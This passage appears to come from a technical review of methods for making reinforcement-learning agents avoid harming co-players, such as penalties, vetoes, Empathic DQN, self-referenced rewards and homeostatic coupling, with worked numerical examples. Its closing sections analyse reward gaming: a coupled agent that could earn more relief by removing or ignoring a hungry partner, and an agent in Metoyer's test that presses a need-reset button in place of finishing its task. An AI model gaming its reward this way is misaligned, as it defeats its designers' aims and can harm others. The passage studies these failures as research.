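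Another difficulty is that rarer harm can require a larger penalty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies an agent that can ask a person before acting, and a person who can oversee it, both at some cost. In this setting, a penalty guarantees safety if it exceeds the combined cost divided by (1 − γ)η, where η is the smallest probability of a violation under any unsafe policy. With a combined cost of 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the penalty must exceed 20 for this guarantee if η is 0.1, and 2,000 if η is 0.001. If violations under unsafe policies can be arbitrarily rare, the formula gives no finite penalty.

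A penalty may be unable to produce the result the designer wants, even when the limits are known. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with the problem of choosing x between 0 and π/2 to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If cos x measures how badly the agent does the task, sin x measures the harm and the limit is 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6. Replacing the limit with a weighted penalty on sin x never gives this answer. Any weight below 1 gives π/2, where harm exceeds the limit, and any weight above 1 gives 0, where there is no harm but the task is done as badly as possible. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering one can look like routine tuning, while relaxing a stated limit is easy to see.

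Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about objectives that depend only on what actually happens, including those that penalise harmful actions by any amount. If the user cares about outcomes as well as about which action the agent takes, every such objective leads to harm under some shift in the probabilities of outcomes. This is because harm, as they define it, depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the objective contains no information about that. A penalty that works well in training may therefore fail after the environment changes.

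In most current experiments, the rewards are small and known in advance, so a large enough penalty for a listed harm works. Balogh's objection matters more for an agent whose tasks or rewards change after the designer sets the penalty.

### Putting harm first

Balogh's own remedy is the veto described earlier, which lets the agent choose only among permitted actions and so, in effect, gives every forbidden action a value of minus infinity. Balogh proves that if the agent's values can be any numbers and the values of permitted actions stay unchanged, only this guarantees a permitted choice. A version without infinities maps the values of permitted actions into the range from 1 to 2 and those of forbidden actions into the range from 0 to 1, keeping the order within each group, so the agent makes the same choices as under the veto. Both versions guarantee a permitted choice because they put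 whether an action is permitted ahead of its value.

The argument shows that anyone who wants a guarantee against harm at every possible level of reward needs a veto. A veto is a constraint, so the argument does not show how to prevent harm without constraints. In the four-person test, agents with a learned measure of harm and a veto reached the unavoidable rate of 0.0118 in four runs out of five. In the fifth, they kept causing avoidable lapses at a rate of 0.199 per step. Their measure covered only the immediate result of an action, so they could carry on with their own task when the water was poisoned and only two steps remained. One step later, every choice was harmful. Balogh set a pass mark of 0.001 before the test, which no agent could have met, and counts the whole test as failed.

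*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also puts rules before reward. Its agent learns one Q-function for violations and another for reward. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In a small simulated town, a taxi trained this way scored 77 of the 79 available points without breaking its rules against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road.

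In a second version of the town, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger, and the ban on speeding did not apply to a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening. The taxi learned to wait until evening, pick up its passenger and speed, without breaking any rule. The quality of the result therefore depends on how well someone writes the rules.

### Which premises a designer can drop

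Dropping each premise of the theorem leads to a different kind of method. The last row concerns an unstated assumption of Balogh's theorem.

| Premise | How to drop it | What results |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is the agent's own return | Add a term for the co-player's condition | Reward modification, through a hand-written penalty or an intrinsic reward |
| The agent's reward does not depend on what happens to the co-player | Let co-players thank, retaliate or leave | Harm avoidance that lasts as long as it pays |
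| The agent's inputs contain no harm labels | Show it the labels | Little by itself, because nothing in the objective rewards using them |
| The starting parameters do not depend on what counts as harm | Start from an agent that has already learned some concern | A disposition that later training may wear away |
| The learning rule uses only the objective and the starting parameters | Add a second training signal | A constraint, if the signal is a cost for harm, or a change in the network's representation, if the signal acts on that |
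| The agent does whatever it has learned to do | Filter its actions | A shield or veto |

Dropping the first premise does not always make the agent respond to harm as such. Bussmann and colleagues added to their robot's objective an estimate of the cat's situation, based on the robot's own experience. The less selfish they made the robot, the less often it harmed the cat and the worse it did at surviving. It did less harm because events that are bad for the robot are usually bad for the cat too. It would behave the same way if being hit were good for the cat, because it has no information about what is good or bad for the cat itself.

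The theorem excludes this kind of help because it lets the harm labels vary while everything else stays the same. In most real environments the labels do not vary freely. Co-players run out of the same food as the agent, bump into the same walls and need the same time to travel, so an agent that knows what is bad for itself already knows a good deal about what is bad for them. Its judgement of harm then still comes from the designer, but through a reward written for another purpose. How much the agent can learn this way depends on how similar it is to its co-players. For example, a battery-powered robot learns nothing about thirst from its own reward.

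Balogh says the theorem does not rule out concern arising from richer training, or show that a large language model's knowledge about care has no effect. Such a model begins task training with parameters shaped by text from people who had been hurt, had hurt others or had tried not to. If different things harmed people, they would have written different text, and the model would have started from different parameters. The theorem's premise of equal starting points fails because a harm signal has entered the parameters before task training. If the task reward does not depend on harm, task training adds no further harm signal, and the theorem does not determine how much of the earlier influence survives.

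## Judging another's situation by one's own experience

The perspective swap uses an agent's own reward as information about harm to others. The learner evaluates a co-player's situation as if it were in that situation itself, and the result influences its behaviour. Nobody has to list harmful events or infer the co-player's goals from its choices.

### Empathic Deep Q-Learning

Bussmann and colleagues introduced Empathic Deep Q-Learning (Empathic DQN), which is loosely modelled on the golden rule of treating others as one would like to be treated. It trains two networks. The first, Q, is an ordinary deep Q-network that estimates the agent's own return. The second, Q_emp, estimates a mixture of that return and the value of the co-player's situation, and the agent uses Q_emp to choose its actions.

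1. The agent acts, receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′. The algorithm trains Q towards the usual target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
2. The program locates the nearest co-player and builds a second version of the new state, s′_swap, in which the agent and the co-player have exchanged places.
3. It applies Q to s′_swap. The highest value there is the return the agent would expect if it stood where the co-player now stands.
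4. It trains Q_emp towards the target

y_emp = β y + (1 − β) γ max Q(s′_swap, a′)

The designer chooses the selfishness β between 0 and 1. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at β = 0 it pursues only its estimate of the co-player's return.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays in operation, γ is 0.99, and a cat stands in its way. The numbers are invented. If the robot runs into the cat, nothing dangerous remains in the room and the robot's next state is worth 95, but being in the cat's place would be worth 0 to the robot because it would be out of action. If the robot steps aside, its own next state and the cat's are each worth 80.

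| Action | Own target y | Discounted value of the cat's place | y_emp at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run into the cat | 1 + 0.99 × 95 = 95.05 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Step aside | 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 |

A robot that considers only its own reward runs into the cat. The empathic robot steps aside for any β below about 0.84, because the cat would lose far more than the robot would gain.

The formula has a weakness that this example does not show. Both terms use Q, which describes an agent that cares only about itself and has only ever met a randomly moving cat. So when the robot evaluates the cat's position, it estimates the danger of standing next to another wandering cat rather than a robot that may be heading straight for it. The robot recognises a collision on the next step, but can underestimate the danger of a move that leaves it without a harmless option two steps later.

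### The cat and the batteries

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds and averaged the results over five runs. In the first, the robot shared a room with the cat for up to 500 steps. When they collided, whichever had been above or to the right disabled the other. The cat left the room if it was disabled, and the episode ended if the robot was. For comparison, they trained an ordinary DQN with a hand-written penalty of −100 for harming the cat.

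Both the penalty and a lower β reduced the number of harmed cats. The less selfish robots learned more slowly because the cat was the only danger in the room, and sparing it meant learning to dodge it for hundreds of steps. They eventually learned to survive without harming it.

In the second world, the robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. Each agent's first battery was worth 1, its second 0.9, its third 0.8, and so on. An agent that takes all nine earns 5.4, while a split of five and four gives the pair a total of 7.4. The state included how many batteries each agent held, so after the swap the robot could apply to the human what it had learned about the falling value of its own batteries. Robots with a lower β took fewer. The division was most equal at β = 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot collected fewer batteries than the human.

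The swap was hand-coded. The program always had the cat's position, even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view, and it could handle only one co-player at a time.

### Understanding without concern

Empathic DQN estimates how the co-player is faring and gives that estimate weight in the agent's choices. An agent that makes the estimate but gives it no weight may become more harmful.

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that infers a co-player's hidden goal by running its own policy from the co-player's position. The agent adjusts its guess until its own policy would have chosen the action the co-player took. Across three games, it inferred the goal correctly in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes.

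The method helped the pair in a game where both players received the same reward. In another game, two players needed the same scarce items, and only one could complete its recipe. An agent using the method won 75% to 80% of these games, and opponents without it won 15% to 20%. The agent used its understanding of the co-player to get to the items first.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also uses perspective-taking to predict what co-players will do. The agent then gives each co-player a share of its reward according to how much that co-player's action benefited the agent. This protects the agent from exploitation, but a co-player whose actions don't affect the agent receives nothing, so the method gives the agent no incentive to avoid harming a bystander.

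### Applying a model of one's own reward to others

Mohamed and colleagues apply the perspective swap to groups of learners. They build on social preferences, which are terms in an agent's objective that depend on how others are doing. Earlier methods of this kind, such as the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, let every agent see the others' rewards. In Mohamed and colleagues' method, each agent receives everyone's observations and actions during training, but only its own reward.

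Each agent fits a model that predicts its reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the model to a co-player's transitions to estimate the reward it would have received in the co-player's place. Because every observation is centred on the agent that makes it, no one has to build a state by hand in which the two agents have swapped places. The agent also trains the model on stored examples of its own rewarded moments so that the model doesn't forget rare events. Otherwise, the model of an agent that spends all its time cleaning could stop predicting the reward for eating an apple.

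The agent adds up these estimates for each co-player, with older ones counting for less. The agent can also add its own estimate of the future return from the co-player's current position. The resulting scores go into one of three social terms. In the examples, the agent's own score is 6, its two co-players' scores are 2 and 4, and every weight that applies is 1.

| Social term | What it adds | Example |
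|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | A weight times the others' average score | 3 |
| Social value orientation | A weight times (cos φ × own score + sin φ × others' average score), where the angle φ sets the balance between self and others | 6.4 at φ = 45° |
| Inequity aversion | Minus a weight times the average amount by which others are ahead, minus another weight times the average amount by which the agent is ahead | −3 |

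Unlike the other two, inequity aversion can give an agent an incentive to harm others, because an agent that dislikes being behind can improve its objective by making whoever is ahead worse off.

Self-referenced reward (SRR) adds the social term to the agent's reward. Self-referenced advantage (SRA) leaves the reward and the critic (the network that predicts the agent's return) unchanged, and changes only how strongly training raises or lowers each action's probability. The agent applies its reward model and critic to a co-player's transitions to calculate a cross score, which measures how much better things went for the co-player than the critic predicted. A benevolent agent adds a weighted average of these cross scores to its own score for the action. If an agent loses reward by pulling a lever that lets two others escape, its own score is low but the cross scores are high, so a large enough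 weight makes pulling the lever more likely.

### Results in three games

Mohamed and colleagues compared these agents with agents trained on their own rewards using proximal policy optimization (PPO), and with agents that had access to everyone's true rewards. In the main experiments, all agents earned reward for the same events, so an agent that modeled its own reward well also modeled everyone else's well.

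The three games are Escape Room and Clean Up, each with five agents, and Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven agents. In Escape Room, at least three agents must pull the lever, losing 1 each, before the others can leave and earn 10 each, so the best possible total is 17. In Commons Harvest, agents can also fire a beam, which makes the shooter lose 1 and the target lose 50. The table shows the group's total return, with its poorest member's return in brackets, both averaged over eight training runs. The SRR agents shown also use the look-ahead.

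| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −0.3 (−0.3) | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| SRA, benevolence | 15.7 (−1) | 1,286 (83) | 416 (9) |
| SRR, inequity aversion | 17 (−1) | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0) |
| True rewards, benevolence | 17 (−1) | 1,530 (0) | 657 (1) |
| True rewards, inequity aversion | 17 (−1) | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |

In Escape Room, plain PPO agents never learned to pull the lever, since pulling it only benefits somebody else. A self-referenced agent learns from its own escapes that reaching the open door is worth 10, and it recognises that reward when a co-player gets there. However, only three of the 16 self-referenced versions came within 10% of the best total with five agents, and only two did with seven or more. Larger groups also weakened SRA, because its update averages over all the other agents, which dilutes the effect of any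 one action. With twelve agents, SRA with benevolence earned nothing.

In Clean Up, the inequity-averse SRR agents did better than the inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards. This may be due to the look-ahead rather than self-reference, because the agents with true rewards had no look-ahead in this comparison. A total of past rewards makes an agent that has just eaten seem far ahead of one that has been cleaning, although apples will soon grow for the cleaner as well. The look-ahead corrects this, and it roughly doubled the SRR agents' total reward.

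The results are weakest in Commons Harvest, the only one of the three games in which agents can attack each other, which they do with a beam. SRA with benevolence doubled the total of plain PPO, and its agents ate their apples about four times later on average, but the poorest agent got less than under plain PPO. Without the look-ahead, SRR agents with benevolence averaged −1,604, a total that only the beam can produce, although results varied enormously between runs. With nine agents, SRA with benevolence fell to −3,770. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the reward model was hard to train in this game because the large beam penalty dominated what it learned. Agents that ignored their co-players and only rescaled their own rewards left the poorest among them with 31, more than any agents with a social preference did.

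In another test, each agent could see only a small window of the map. Reward estimates remained accurate, correlating at 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. SRA with benevolence still produced about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, but SRR with inequity aversion and the look-ahead produced none. Agents with true rewards also collapsed when given the look-ahead. The look-ahead used the critic to estimate value from parts of the map where the critic had never learned to do so, and the agents reacted to nonexistent gaps between themselves and others.

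### Who bears the cost

A high total return can hide a new harm if it depends on a few agents doing nearly all the work that earns no reward. In Clean Up, among the most productive agents with true rewards, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. SRA with benevolence raised the poorest agent's return to 83, but the two poorest still did 89% of the cleaning. Among the SRR agents with inequity aversion, the two poorest did 51%, closer to an equal share of 40%, and the group's total was only about 12% below the highest.

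In Escape Room, the same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, which reduced the value of further gains for an agent that had been ahead. This spread the penalty among the agents, and with SRR and inequity aversion, the poorest agent went from losing 1 per episode to gaining 1.3. The group's total fell from 17 to 13.1 because the agents had no way to agree on who should pull the lever in a given episode. Exactly three agents pulled it at the first step in only 18% of episodes, the share expected if each decided independently.

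In another version of Clean Up, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. An agent that judges others by its own reward cannot detect this difference. Groups of such agents still left their poorest member better off than groups that saw each other's true rewards. With inequity aversion, the poorest member earned 224 instead of 117. But the agents that could see the difference didn't respond to it, and those who valued apples more ate about as many as everyone else. The test therefore cannot show whether judging others by one's own values misleads an agent. It is also a mild test, because every agent still wanted apples.

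### Which of the three methods the swap avoids

None of these methods uses a list of harms or inverse reinforcement learning, and none restricts the agent's actions. They differ in what they do to the objective.

| Method | What the agent maximises | Where a harm signal enters | Who decided what counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic DQN | An estimate of its own and the co-player's return combined | The swapped state | The author of the learner's own reward |
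| Self-referenced reward (SRR) | Its own return plus a social term | The reward | The author of the learner's own reward |
| Self-referenced advantage (SRA) | No fixed objective, though updates favour others' estimated gains as well as its own | The weighting of policy updates | The author of the learner's own reward |

Bussmann and colleagues describe Empathic DQN as a way to maximise an estimate of both agents' combined reward. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that SRR is non-potential-based reward shaping, because a social preference is meant to change which policies are best. Both methods are therefore "without reward shaping" only in the loose sense.

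SRA seems closer to the strict reading because it leaves the reward unchanged, but it does not meet it either, since its agents are not trained to pursue their own return alone. With benevolence, SRA has nearly the same effect as a modified reward. If the cross scores use only the ordinary discount, they add up to the co-player's future estimated rewards minus the critic's value of the co-player's starting position. The agent's action cannot affect that starting value, so it cancels out on average. The remaining term changes the policy in the same direction as adding a share of the co-players' estimated rewards to the agent's own. In practice, SRA discounts later errors more heavily and rescales the scores in every batch, so the weight on the others drifts during training, which is why Mohamed and colleagues say that SRA does not maximise any fixed objective.

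The designer still has to choose a weight. Bussmann and colleagues varied β by hand, and Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 candidate settings for five-agent Clean Up.

### A co-player with different needs

The learner judges harm by its own reward, so the swap protects a co-player only from things that would also hurt the learner. The swap can also make an agent cause harm that an indifferent agent would not.

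Suppose a robot's battery lasts longer in the cold, so its designer gives it a reward of 1 for every step in a cold room and 0.5 for every step in a warm one. The robot works in a cold room. A cat is asleep in a closed, heated room, and the robot can switch off that room's heating, which takes one step and loses it a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, staying in a cold room forever has a value of 100, and staying in a warm one has a value of 50.

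An agent that learns only from its own reward leaves the heating on, because switching it off lowers its return from 100 to 99. For an Empathic DQN agent, the swapped value of the cat's room is 49.5 if the heating stays on and 99 if it goes off. At β = 0.5, the combined value is 74.75 for leaving the heating on and 99 for switching it off, so the robot switches it off, as it would for any β below 0.98. The more weight the robot gives to the cat, the more strongly it prefers to switch the heating off, which leaves the cat cold. Training doesn't correct this mistake, because the cat's shivering never affects the robot's reward. A self-referenced agent would make the same mistake, since its reward model would score the cat's cold room as an improvement.

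Bussmann and colleagues recognise the problem and give the example of a robot that earns reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would be bad for a cat. One of their suggestions is a silver rule, under which the agent counts only negative rewards when it evaluates a co-player's situation. In the heating example, this would stop the robot from switching off the heating, because neither room gives a negative reward. But the result depends on where the designer happens to put zero. If the designer had written 0 for the cold room and −0.5 for the warm one, the robot would look after itself in the same way, provided the task has no end. The warm room would now count as a harm, though, and the robot would switch off the heating to spare the cat.

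Another suggestion is to let a co-player signal when it has suffered a large loss. This would correct the mistake, but the signal comes from outside the learner's experience, and someone has to decide what it should indicate. Bussmann and colleagues also propose a platinum rule, under which the agent treats others as they would like to be treated. This might require inverse reinforcement learning, with the perspective swap used only as a first guess about an unfamiliar co-player.

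A robot that has learned to avoid falling and being crushed has a reasonable first estimate of how to keep others safe, but it cannot tell from its own reward which of its other preferences they share.

### Learning where the co-player differs

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, criticise Empathic DQN for assuming that the co-player shares the learner's values. Their learner watches the co-player, infers its reward by inverse reinforcement learning, and trains on a mixture of that reward and its own. The weight on its own reward falls when an action leaves the co-player much worse off than the learner and rises when the learner itself is in trouble.

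Senadeera and colleagues tested this in a version of Pacman in which the learner earned 50 for harming a ghost after eating a power pellet. In the smallest maze, the average weight on the learner's own reward was 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got the learner killed. The sympathetic agent harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more games. The researchers suspect that always avoiding the ghost is easier to learn, so harming it may have benefited the learner less than the reward of 50 suggests.

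The inferred reward could also be wrong. In two other grid worlds, the learner could open a door that gave the co-player access to pellets. When the whole supply was behind the door, the algorithm estimated a strongly positive value of 10.8 for the co-player from opening it. When only one pellet was behind the door and the benefit came later, the estimate was −2.3, although opening it still helped the co-player.

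Senadeera, George and colleagues combine this approach with the perspective swap in *EMOTE*. They assume that the two agents' goals are analogous, meaning that everything one agent values has a counterpart that the other values about as much. A learner that wants red pellets can then understand a co-player that wants green ones. An "imagination network" is trained to redraw the co-player's state so that the learner's own value function would choose the action the co-player took. A second training term keeps the changes small. In the experiments, the network usually gave the co-player's pellets the colour of the learner's own and replaced the learner's pellets with bare floor. The learner then applies its value function to the redrawn state to get the co-player's values, and works out the co-player's reward from them.

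In two games where the learner could earn reward by harming the co-player, the selfish agent's harm rate was 0.50 in the first game and 0.29 in the second. The earlier sympathetic agent's rates were 0.45 and 0.12. The two versions of EMOTE had harm rates of 0.24 and 0.17 in the first game and 0.10 and 0.12 in the second. Both won more often than the sympathetic agent in both games. The margins of error were wide, around 0.1. A version in which the designers wrote the rule for exchanging pellet colours had the lowest harm rates, 0.10 and 0.03, but won less often than EMOTE.

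If EMOTE had observed the cat choosing warm rooms, it could learn to redraw a warm room as a cold one, and the robot would then leave the heating on. But it learns this from the co-player's behaviour, and Senadeera and colleagues describe EMOTE as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that it fails when the co-player's goals are more complex than the learner's or have no counterpart among the learner's goals. For example, a robot that collects objects may have no experience that corresponds to a co-player's wish to explore.

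## Making another's condition part of one's own

The perspective swap estimates how a learner would fare in a co-player's place, whereas coupling uses the co-player's own condition. The designer gives the learner an internal state to maintain, such as an energy level, and makes its reward depend on the co-player's state as well. The learner's reward then falls when the co-player goes hungry.

### Rewards for staying in balance

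Animals keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar close to a fixed level, which biologists call homeostasis. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) propose that an outcome is rewarding if it meets a bodily need, and prove that seeking such rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

The theory measures need by a drive D. It is 0 when the internal state is at its set point, the level the body tries to hold, and it grows as the state moves away. The reward at each step is the fall in the drive,

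r = β (D_t − D_{t+1})

where β is a positive constant. A meal earns reward when the agent is hungry and can cost it reward when it is full.

Because the reward is a difference, the return has a simple form. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives the return for an endless run with β = 1 as the drive at the start minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later drives. The agent therefore does best by keeping the drive low throughout. It cannot gain by letting a need grow and then relieving it, because the loss comes first and discounting shrinks the later relief. The same holds for a partner's need once the two are coupled, so the agent cannot gain by starving its partner and then feeding it.

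### Sharing food through a mesh

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, applied this reward to a situation taken from experiments with capuchin monkeys. Two monkeys sit on either side of a mesh, and the one that can reach food shares it with the other. In the simplest simulation, the agent with food (the Possessor) can eat it or pass it, and the other agent (the Partner) cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy falls to Low with probability 0.1 at every step, and it stays Low until the agent gets food. The run restarts if either agent stays Low for ten steps.

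The drive is the negative logarithm of how desirable a state is, which Yoshida and Man set at 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. This gives a drive of 0.05 for High and 3.00 for Low. Coupling adds the Partner's drive to the Possessor's with a weight w of 0.5:

D = D_possessor + w D_partner

Suppose the Possessor is High, the Partner is Low and β is 1.

| Action | What happens | Expected reward without coupling | Expected reward with coupling |
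|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | The Possessor stays High and the Partner stays Low | 0 | 0 |
| Pass | The Partner becomes High, and the Possessor falls to Low with probability 0.1 | −0.29 | 1.18 |

Without coupling, the Possessor always does best by eating, because passing food can only hurt it. With coupling, passing is more rewarding than eating in this state for any w above 0.1. If both are Low, a coupled Possessor gets 2.94 for eating and 1.47 for passing, so it feeds itself first.

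When the Partner collapses, the run also ends for the Possessor, but a Possessor without coupling loses nothing from this once it is High, because the most it can still earn is 0. If it had earned 1 for every step it survived, feeding the Partner could have increased its total reward even without coupling. The result that concern for one's own balance produces no sharing therefore depends on rewarding only changes in the drive.

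### Knowing about a need and being affected by it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing another's state, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. Yoshida and Man tested four kinds of Possessor, training each 20 times. One had neither form of empathy, and one had only the cognitive form, seeing the Partner's energy as an extra input. A third had only the affective form, with the coupling term but no view of the Partner's energy, and the fourth had both.

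Only the coupled Possessors learned to share. Without coupling, a Possessor that saw the Partner's energy did no better than one that didn't, as one would expect from Balogh's theorem, and its runs stayed short. Seeing the Partner's energy did help coupled Possessors. Those that couldn't see it passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it, while those that could see it passed food more selectively when the Partner was Low.

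In a second environment, the Possessor moved along a row of five cells, with food at one end and the Partner at the other. Energy now fell by 0.003 per step and rose by 0.1 with each meal. The set point was 0, the drive was the square of the energy, β was 100, and the run ended if either agent's energy left the range from −1 to 1. Too much food was therefore harmful too. Feeding a Partner at −0.5 lowers its drive from 0.25 to 0.16 and gives a coupled Possessor a reward of 4.5, while feeding one at 0.5 raises the drive from 0.25 to 0.36 and gives a reward of −5.5. Possessors again learned to help only under coupling. Those that couldn't see the Partner's energy fed it at many different energy levels, so its drive varied widely.

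The third environment was an open field where both agents could move, fetch food and pass it when close together. At each step, either agent could, with probability 0.0005, have an accident that dropped its energy to −0.7 and left it unable to move. If its partner didn't feed it, the injured agent's energy would reach −1 about 300 steps later and end the run. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for an injured partner and get it moving again. Agents without coupling did not, even when they could see each other's energy.

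### Reading a partner's need from its expression

In these experiments, the simulator gave the Partner's true energy to the Possessor or its reward formula. Yoshida and Man then removed that access. The same fixed random network turned each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers that the other agent could see. The Possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression. The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the row of cells, with 95% confidence intervals, when the Possessor received the decoded energy as an input, as part of its drive, or both.

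| Decoder | Input only | Drive only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 342 ± 36 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained | 295 ± 26 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An unfed Partner that starts at 0 lasts about 333 steps, so the Possessors without coupling were evidently letting it starve. Training the decoder more than doubled survival for Possessors with both, but for those with coupling alone the difference is within the margins of error. Surprisingly, even an untrained decoder helped, which it didn't in the food-sharing game. Yoshida and Man suspect that representing energy as a continuous number is part of the reason.

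The decoder is a perspective swap applied to expressions, so it relies on both agents showing hunger in the same way.

### Predicting a partner and valuing its welfare

The Partner behind the mesh can't take advantage of the Possessor. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied concern between players who can exploit each other. They used active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks the action with the lowest "expected free energy". In their model, this comes down to the payoffs the agent expects, plus a bonus for learning more about the partner. The agent scores each action by

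(1 − λ) × its own expected payoff + λ × the partner's expected payoff

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's concern for the partner. A separate part of the agent predicts what the partner will do.

The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator 0. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating scores higher than defecting by 5λ − p − 1. Cooperating is therefore better when λ exceeds (1 + p)/5, which is 0.4 against a partner certain to cooperate and 0.2 against one certain to defect. The threshold is lower against a defector because cooperating raises that partner's payoff by 4, from 1 to 5, and lowers the agent's by only 1.

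Agents in the simulations chose with some randomness, so cooperation rose steeply but not all at once as λ increased. When both players had the same λ, they cooperated with each other in about 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. Better prediction did not make up for a lack of concern. Pairs with λ = 0 never cooperated with each other, whether or not they could learn about each other, while pairs that could learn and had λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. With the partner's λ fixed at 0.7, learning about the partner raised mutual cooperation by at most 5.8 percentage points, and only where the agent was already close to cooperating.

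When an agent with λ = 0.6 met one with λ = 0, it cooperated while its partner defected, and it earned 4.99 less per round than its partner, out of a largest possible gap of 5. Against a program that always defected, it predicted the defection almost perfectly and still cooperated. At λ = 0.6, cooperating scores higher than defecting by 2 − p, which is at least 1 for any p, so no prediction about its partner can change the agent's choice.

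Albarracin and colleagues suggest making λ depend on how much concern the partner appears to have, though they haven't built this into the model. This would protect the agent, but it might then harm a partner whose defections were mistakes, or a bystander that has no way to show concern. The prisoner's dilemma exaggerates this trade-off, because in that game refusing to be exploited and harming the partner are the same action. In a richer environment, an agent could stop giving food to an exploiter without taking any from it.

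### What the designer changes

With coupling, the designer doesn't need to list harmful events, because a partner's hunger counts the same whether the learner stole its food, blocked its path or failed to help. But the designer still chooses whose state counts, how heavily, and what the set point is. Yoshida and Man describe coupling the agents' internal states, but an earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), calls the coupling a term in the individual's reward function, as the formula shows.

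| Method | What the agent maximises | Where a harm signal enters | Who decided what counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic coupling | Relief of its own need and half its partner's | The reward | The designer of the drive formula |
| Coupling through a decoder | The same, with the partner's need estimated | The reward, by way of the partner's expression | The designer of the drive formula |
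| Active inference with λ | A weighted sum of both players' payoffs | The score of each action | Whoever set the partner's payoffs |

All three change what the agent maximises, so they fit only the loose reading of "without reward shaping". A designer could meet the strict reading by building the coupling into the hardware, so that a partner's hunger drained the learner's own battery, because the learner would then maximise its own return under an unchanged reward formula. Its incentives would be much the same, though, and the designer would have made the same choice in the hardware instead of the reward.

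The homeostatic formula penalizes lasting harm only once, because it depends on changes in the partner's drive. It is potential-based shaping with −βD as the potential, except that one γ is missing. The missing γ lets it change the agent's behaviour, but the effect is small beside that of an ordinary reward. In the row of cells, an injury that permanently took the Partner from 0 to −0.5 would reduce the Possessor's reward by 0.5 × 100 × 0.25 = 12.5, once. Yoshida and Man's agents had no other reward to earn. With γ = 0.99, an agent that could gain an extra 1 per step for ever by causing the injury would value that gain at 100, which outweighs the penalty. Penalizing the agent for the partner's drive at every step, instead of for changes in it, would make the penalty last as long as the harm does.

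### Relief without help

A coupled agent does best by lowering a number, and helping the partner is only one way to do that. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses "sympathy reward" for the pleasure people feel when their friends seem happy and the displeasure they feel when their friends seem to suffer. This motivates people to relieve suffering, but also to avoid noticing it. They can think about something else, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, start seeing them as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they avoid doing so. Part of his explanation is that people also enjoy the thought that others admire their compassion.

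The food-sharing game can illustrate how a coupled agent would evaluate such escapes. When the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, the combined drive is 1.55. This example assumes that the Possessor has some options the game doesn't offer, and it ignores the risk to the Possessor's own energy.

| What the Possessor does | Drive afterwards | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds the Partner | 0.08 | 1.47 |
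| Removes the Partner, whose need then counts as 0 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Looks away, if a need it cannot see counts as 0 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Watches a well-fed animal instead, if only the one it watches counts | 0.08 | 1.47 |

Removing the Partner earns slightly more reward than feeding it and only has to be done once, while a fed Partner is hungry again in about ten steps. Yoshida and Man's Possessors had no such options, because they couldn't hurt the Partner directly and always received its state or expression. Their experiments therefore show that coupled agents help when they have no other way to get relief.

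Metoyer tested an agent that had no partner but could sometimes relieve its needs without doing its task. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned a reward for reaching the goal and a homeostatic reward for relieving three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. In some versions it could also press a button that reset all three needs to 0. The agent solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. Metoyer calculated that the agent would have earned more reward by completing the task. At the settings tested, pressing the button once or twice and then reaching the goal was worth at least 1.46, while a run that failed to reach the goal could earn at most 0.75.

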